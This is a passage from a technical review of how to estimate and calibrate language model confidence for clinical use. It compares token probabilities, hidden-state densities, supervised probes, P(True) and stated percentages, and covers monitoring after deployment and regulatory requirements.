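For sepsis, the token probabilities have the lowest ECE in the table, although they were no better than guessing. They were all between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition, so the ECE mostly reflects how common each condition was. Sepsis was present in 43% of patients, arrhythmia in 16% and heart failure in 11%, so a constant 0.33 is closest to the actual rate for sepsis and furthest from it for heart failure.

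There are two reasons for some caution about these numbers. If no probability exceeded 0.337 and 43% of patients had sepsis, the ECE should be at least 0.093, not 0.07. Also, two options with equal scores should each get 0.5, so the narrow band of probabilities around one-third may partly come from how the program extracted the scores.

Mistral's hidden states contained information that its token probabilities didn't. XGBoost trained on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.711 for sepsis, almost as high as the baseline. The comparison is unequal because XGBoost was trained on labeled patients, while the token probabilities were used without labels. However, using labels to recalibrate the token probabilities would have helped little, because their AUROC was 0.5 and recalibration could only have returned the base rate.

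Small changes to the input had large effects. Adding the patient's sex to the text lowered the ECE of Llama's stated percentages for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01. This probably happened because Llama's typical answer moved from a high percentage to one near 11%, since the percentages barely ranked patients. Adding ethnicity lowered the AUROC of Mistral's hidden states for sepsis from 0.711 to 0.639. Validating one version of the prompt would therefore have provided very little information about the other.

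Both models are now old, and the study covers one medical center and three diagnoses. Newer models may well do better, but the scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies report calibration.

### When the questions change

A validated threshold applies only to questions like those in the validation set, and so does the conformal guarantee. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a way to test, before deployment, how a threshold performs when the types of cases change. The builder sets the threshold on familiar medical cases, then applies it unchanged to datasets that stand in for new types. After deployment, a hospital can monitor three signals.

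| Signal | Needs graded answers? | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of questions with low density | No | Familiar questions whose correct answers have changed |
| Share of questions referred | No | Wrong answers with high confidence |
| Errors in a random sample of accepted answers | Yes | Small increases in the error rate |

Suppose the system receives 1,000 questions a day. If 1% of the validation questions had a density below some threshold, about ten a day should fall below it now, and 25 would be a strong sign of change. If the system normally refers 400 questions a day, that number should vary by about 15 from day to day by chance, so 450 would also deserve attention. Both counts are available the same day, before anyone grades an answer.

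Audits detect changes more slowly. If reviewers check 100 accepted answers a week and the error rate jumps from 0.1% to 1%, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. If the rate only doubles, they will find one about every five weeks instead of every ten, and it could take years to be sure that anything has changed. Audits are still essential because they are the only one of the three signals that measures correctness. If a new guideline changes the recommended dose of a drug, the old answer becomes wrong, but the question's density and the answer's confidence stay the same.

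The audit has to include confident answers. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) sends physicians the cases with the least support from their earlier decisions on similar patients. In a simulation, this reached a 5% error rate among the unreviewed cases with 28% less review than selecting cases by the model's stated confidence, and 46% less than selecting them at random. It also estimated the errors left in the unreviewed cases. That estimate relies on the confidence being right, and reviewing a few of those cases at random would test it.

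### What a density adds

A recalibrated score alone can't show whether a question resembles those used for recalibration. If those questions were all about adults, the system could use a density over questions or hidden states to detect that a question about a newborn is unusual, and refer it for review even if the confidence score is high.

The evidence for this use is mostly indirect, and the tests of densities and distances on unfamiliar input described earlier had mixed results. Agnimo and colleagues tested estimators that included distance-based scores and concluded that uncertainty is often only weakly linked to hallucination. It is hard to find evidence that anyone has used a density to detect a loss of calibration in a deployed language model.

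To test whether density adds useful information, a builder can take answers with about the same recalibrated confidence, split them by density, and compare the error rates. With 500 answers in each half, error rates of 10% and 5% would differ by about three standard errors, and density would be adding something useful. Errors are too rare above 0.999 confidence for a test this small, so the builder would have to run it at a lower confidence and hope that the result carries over.

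A density filter can also make a system look better than it is. The FDA describes two hypothetical skin disease detectors with the same diagnostic model but different quality filters. The one that discards more images seems more accurate because some of the images it discards are difficult rather than low quality. The FDA's draft guidance recommends reporting how many cases a filter removes and recalculating performance as if the model had failed on all of them. If a filter removes 10% of cases and the model is right on 95% of the rest, the worst-case accuracy is 85.5%. Removed cases that go to a pharmacist aren't errors, but reviewing them adds to the cost.

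### What official texts require

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 sets no numerical level and doesn't mention calibration or confidence for individual outputs. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. A provider could comply by declaring an overall accuracy, which wouldn't help a clinician decide whether to trust a particular answer.

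The FDA's draft guidance is much more detailed, but it isn't binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. It says that information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs helps reviewers interpret them, and mentions studies of how much the outputs vary when someone repeats a measurement. For continuous risk scores, it suggests methods such as calibration plots and decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of acting on a score against the harm. It also recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates, success criteria fixed before the study, and results for subgroups such as sex, age and clinical site.

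Neither Article 15 nor the draft guidance requires a calibrated confidence for each output. The draft guidance does recommend that labeling explain what a model's output means and any additional metrics shown with it, which would include a displayed confidence. A manufacturer that displays 0.999 would need evidence for that number, and the sample sizes above indicate roughly how much.

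## Why these estimators are rarely deployed

Companies are largely free to choose how they estimate confidence, and they have three simpler alternatives to a likelihood or a density. They can train a supervised probe on the model's hidden states, ask the model whether its answer is true (P(True)), or ask it to state its confidence as a number.

The claim that companies rarely deploy density estimators is only an inference. Comparisons such as the one by Agnimo and colleagues test methods on benchmark questions and don't survey products, and a company could run a density filter without announcing it. A lack of software isn't the reason, because LM-Polygraph, an open toolkit, already computes Mahalanobis distances. Agnimo and colleagues used its code unchanged.

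### Supervised probes

The simplest supervised probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state h:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a program has to fit 4,097 numbers using graded answers. A full Gaussian has about 8.4 million free parameters, but it can be fitted without graded answers.

A probe learns from the grades which directions in the hidden state predict whether an answer is right. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state records whether the answer is in English or French, and the second averages 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. A density fitted to reference answers that are nearly all in English gives every French answer a low value, right or wrong. A probe trained on graded answers in both languages learns to ignore the first entry and use the second.

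This probably explains why probes tend to rank answers better. In the tests by Phillips and colleagues, for example, a supervised probe did better than the entropy of the predicted density.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe. At each token, PoP measures how much the direction of the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. A small network combines these changes with a summary of all the layers to estimate the risk of an error, and Platt scaling turns the average risk into a probability. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3 8B, PoP had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy with five sampled answers, 0.661 for a simple probe at the last layer, 0.638 for one at layer 16, and 0.561 for perplexity.

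PoP raised the time per token from 24.1 to 24.4 milliseconds, while Badu lists 120.5 for semantic entropy. That figure is exactly five times 24.1, so it leaves out the time to run the entailment model and any saving from generating the five answers in parallel.

PoP's lead over semantic entropy is too small to be good evidence that PoP is better. The test set was 15% of 817 questions, or about 123 answers at one per question, and an AUROC near 0.75 would then have a standard error of about 0.04. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and one of its formulas adds a 64-number vector to a 4,096-number vector, which isn't possible as written. It is safer to conclude that a probe takes almost no time once the model has computed its hidden states.

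A probe requires graded answers for training and access to the model's weights. Probes can also lose accuracy on new kinds of questions, as SAPLMA did when Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on datasets it hadn't been trained on.

### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) needs no training and only one extra pass over a short prompt, but the program must be able to read the probability of the token "true".

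The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues look worse when compared with a constant confidence. Their models rated all four options of each multiple-choice question separately, so a quarter of the rated options were correct. Always giving a confidence of 0.25 would therefore have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. With P(True), four of the six base models had a lower Brier score than this, but only one of the six post-trained models in chat format did (Llama 3.1 70B, with 0.183).

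On the four tasks that Agnimo and colleagues used, P(True) had average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.51, so it was no better than guessing. Larger and newer models may be better at judging their own answers, but a builder still needs to test P(True) on a particular model before relying on it.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest method to add. The developer prompts the model for an answer and a percentage, which takes a few extra tokens, and the program needs only the output text. This works with any commercial model, so it is the natural default even where other methods are more accurate.

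ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested it on 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter calculation, and a quarter the recall of particular words from well-known books. The rest have answers that a model couldn't know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

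Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, which scored 0.367. The larger model in each generation scored better, so a builder who chooses a small model to save money may also get much worse confidence estimates.

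The best scores reflect both high accuracy and informative confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so stating 82.7% every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However, the mix of questions makes this fairly easy, because a model can do well just by recognizing which questions nobody could answer. Even on those questions, the models tended to state 25% when their guesses were right far more often than that.

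*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic problems from a law school admission test, and answers that another model had made up. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on some easy ones.

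Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. A model gets a person's sex and current age and guesses the person's age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for comparison.

| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | True probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
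| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Stated confidence changed in the right direction, but not by enough. Recalibration can correct this on LifeEval, where difficulty and confidence vary together, but a correction fitted to hard questions may not suit easy ones, as in the mathematics tests. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

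Models also tend to round their stated confidence. On LifeEval, the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers and the reasoning models in 61%. A hospital with a threshold of 0.999 can't use a score that jumps from 95% to 100%.

The percentages stated by smaller open models can be far less well calibrated. In the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, six post-trained models in chat format had an average ECE of 0.61 for their stated percentages, about twice that of P(True), and all six had Brier scores above 0.1875. Showing the answer as the user's message lowered the stated percentages by 18 points on average and their ECE by 0.18. It also helped P(True).

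### Training a model to state its confidence

A builder with graded answers and access to the weights can train the stated number directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a version of the Brier score. The model answers a question and then assigns a probability qᵢ to each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss is

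q₀(y − 0)² + q₁(y − 0.01)² + … + q₁₀₀(y − 1)²

This is the average Brier score of the percentages the model might state. Because the Brier score is proper, the average is best when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Training requires grades for the model's answers but no examples of the right confidence.

Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. The average ECE over HotpotQA and four other datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5's ECE stayed at 0.13.

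The training makes stated confidence much better, but it removes much of the method's advantage because the builder now needs graded answers and access to the model's weights, as with a probe. The result still depends on the model and the questions, and a scale of whole percentages can't express 0.999.

### The same tasks for every score

Agnimo and colleagues tested densities, likelihoods and P(True) on the same answers, but did not test supervised probes or stated percentages. The table gives AUROCs for predicting failures, averaged over the three models.

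| Score | Unsupported by document | Wrong short answer | Poorly supported long answer | Accepts a nonexistent thing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
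| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The methods in the last three rows fit densities to hidden states. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. This poor performance is the best-documented reason for not deploying them. On a new task, the string probability will probably work better than any of the three, and it needs no fitting.

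Likelihood scores that take more compute may not be worth using either. Claim-conditioned probability ranked answers much as the string probability did, and so did the string's negative log-likelihood multiplied by the disagreement among ten samples. Both had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with the string probability.

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that densities fail because a hallucinated answer is still a sample from the same model, so its hidden states needn't look unusual. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5 but not one of 0.27, which means failed answers were usually closer to the mean than good ones were.

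Answer length may be the cause. The distances use hidden states averaged over all of an answer's tokens, and an average over many tokens tends to lie closer to the overall mean than an average over a few. If longer answers fail more often, failed answers will have smaller distances. This fits the table, because the distances did worst on the two tasks where length predicted failure best.

The test also put densities at a disadvantage because Agnimo and colleagues fitted them to training answers without selecting the good ones. Between 57% and 96% of the test answers were failures, and if the training answers failed as often, the Gaussians mostly described bad answers. The results are therefore evidence against the standard versions of these scores, but much weaker evidence against a density fitted token by token to correct answers, as Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed.

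### What commercial models expose

A builder can only use the information that a provider makes available. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say that the leading commercial models often don't give direct access to token probabilities, which is one reason the team tested stated confidence.

Michael and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, but they couldn't get log-probabilities from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek's were not usable. They made the comparison for only three of their 11 models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. Stated confidence and token probabilities had similar ECEs, and stated confidence was often slightly better. So even a builder with access to log-probabilities might not gain much from them.

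These observations cover particular models from 2024 and 2025, and providers can change their interfaces at any time. A builder has to check the model and version the system will use, and which probabilities the interface returns.

| What the interface returns | What a program can compute |
| --- | --- |
| Text only | Stated confidence, agreement between samples |
| Log-probability of each token the model writes | String probability, perplexity |
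| Log-probabilities of a few alternatives as well | Comparison of answer letters, P(True) if "true" is among the alternatives |
| Log-probabilities of text that the user supplies | The contrastive posterior, likelihood ratios between two models |
| Hidden states | Probes and densities over hidden states |

The last row requires open weights or a provider willing to run the builder's code. Badu states that PoP can't be used directly with a commercial interface that returns only text or token probabilities. A builder could pass a commercial model's answer through an open model and use its hidden states, but those would show how the open model processes the text, not what happened in the model that wrote it.

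Some density estimators work with any language model, even one whose internals are inaccessible, because they need only the question. A program can embed each question with a separate open model and fit a density to the embeddings. This density can flag unfamiliar questions but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Training data that nobody outside can see

Fitting a density to the language model's training data would be an obvious way to judge familiarity, but for most commercial models, outsiders don't have that data and have to guess what it contains. Michael and colleagues ran a separate analysis to estimate whether their models had seen the life tables behind LifeEval. The benchmark that Agnimo and colleagues used for three of their tasks treats Wikipedia as a stand-in for what a model should know, on the assumption that recent models trained on it.

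Because the training data is closed, builders fit densities to substitutes, such as a public collection of web text or the system's own past questions. Past questions are often the better choice. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether its validation results apply to a new question, and that depends on the questions it used for validation, not on the model's training data. Closed training data is an obstacle to measuring what a model has learned, but it isn't a good reason to avoid a familiarity filter.

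### Refitting after every change

A density fitted to one model's hidden states works only for that model. If someone swapped the first two entries of every hidden state and adjusted the network's weights to match, the model would write exactly the same text, but a Gaussian fitted before the swap would score each of the two entries with parameters fitted to the other. Separately trained models differ in far more complicated ways, so even a minor update can require a new fit.

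Changing the prompt changes the hidden states, because each depends on all the text before it. Choosing another layer means starting again from that layer's states.

The computation is manageable, for example, for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, and a reference set of 1,000 answers with 30 tokens each.

| Step | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| Generate 30,000 tokens at 24.1 milliseconds each | 12 minutes |
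| Store their hidden states from all layers as 16-bit numbers | 7.9 gigabytes |
| Compute 32 covariance matrices | 16 trillion multiplications, or seconds on a modern graphics processor |
| Store the inverse matrices as 32-bit numbers | 2.1 gigabytes |
| Score one new token at every layer | 540 million multiplications, about 7% of the model's own work |
| Grade the 1,000 answers by hand at five minutes each | 83 hours |

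A logistic probe on one layer takes only 16 kilobytes, but 2.1 gigabytes is still small next to the model's 16 gigabytes of parameters. The 7% also agrees with the 5% to 8% extra running time that Vazhentsev and colleagues measured.

Grading takes up nearly all the time. Grading 200 to 500 answers, which was nearly enough for Vazhentsev and colleagues on most datasets, would still take 17 to 42 hours. But a supervised probe also needs new grades after an update, as does recalibrating a string probability or a stated percentage. A density fitted to questions or to ungraded answers needs no grades.

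Refitting is therefore a reason to prefer scores that don't use hidden states, but not a reason to prefer a probe to a density. This argument is also inferred from how the methods work. Benchmark studies don't show how many teams have tried a density and given it up because of maintenance.

### Where a density is worth building

A hospital with 50,000 logged questions and no graded answers can't train a probe. It could still train a network to predict the distribution of answers, as Phillips and colleagues did with 128,000 training samples. If the hospital gets 1,000 questions a day, drawing ten samples for each would exceed that number after 13 days. The network also suits systems that have to check an answer in a single pass. But it ranks answers worse than semantic entropy does, and the hospital would still need graded answers before it could show anyone a probability.

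Densities can also catch errors that competing methods weren't designed to detect. If a faulty cache returns the answer to another patient's question, the text may be fluent and medically correct. A probe trained on right and wrong answers to the same question may have had no such cases in its training data. Phillips and colleagues fitted a density over meanings that detected these mismatches well.

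A density is also worth adding for unfamiliar questions, provided it has passed tests on them. A probe trained on adult doses might give no warning about a newborn's dose, and a stated percentage might not either.

A density can supplement the other scores. A builder who already has grades and hidden states can add distances as extra inputs, as Vazhentsev and colleagues did in their regression, and keep them only if they improve results on held-out questions.

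| Situation | Method to try first | Main thing to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider returns only text, and there is time for one answer | Stated confidence, recalibrated on graded answers | Overconfidence on hard questions and rounding |
| The provider returns only text, and there is time for several answers | Contradictions between sampled answers | Mistakes that the model repeats every time |
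| Token probabilities are available, but there are few grades | String probability, used only to rank answers | Effects of answer length |
| An open base model answers directly, and there is time for many samples | Share of samples with the same meaning | Whether calibration survives on the actual questions |
| Open weights and several hundred grades are available | Supervised probe, or a regression on distances and string probability | Performance on types of question left out of training |
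| The builder can also fine-tune the model | Training on stated confidence | Calibration on each type of question separately |
| There are many past questions but no grades, and answers need checking in one pass | A predicted density over meanings | Whether its entropy tracks the spread of real samples |
| A cache or search step may return text for the wrong question | A density over answer meanings | Similar questions with different answers |
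| New questions may differ from the validated ones | A density or nearest-neighbor distance over questions, with referral to a person | Close and distant unfamiliar sets |
| The answer is a long report | Claim-conditioned probability for each claim | Claims that depend on their context |
| An error is a thousand times as costly as a review | Review by a person until the accepted answers pass a large enough test | Errors among the most confident answers |
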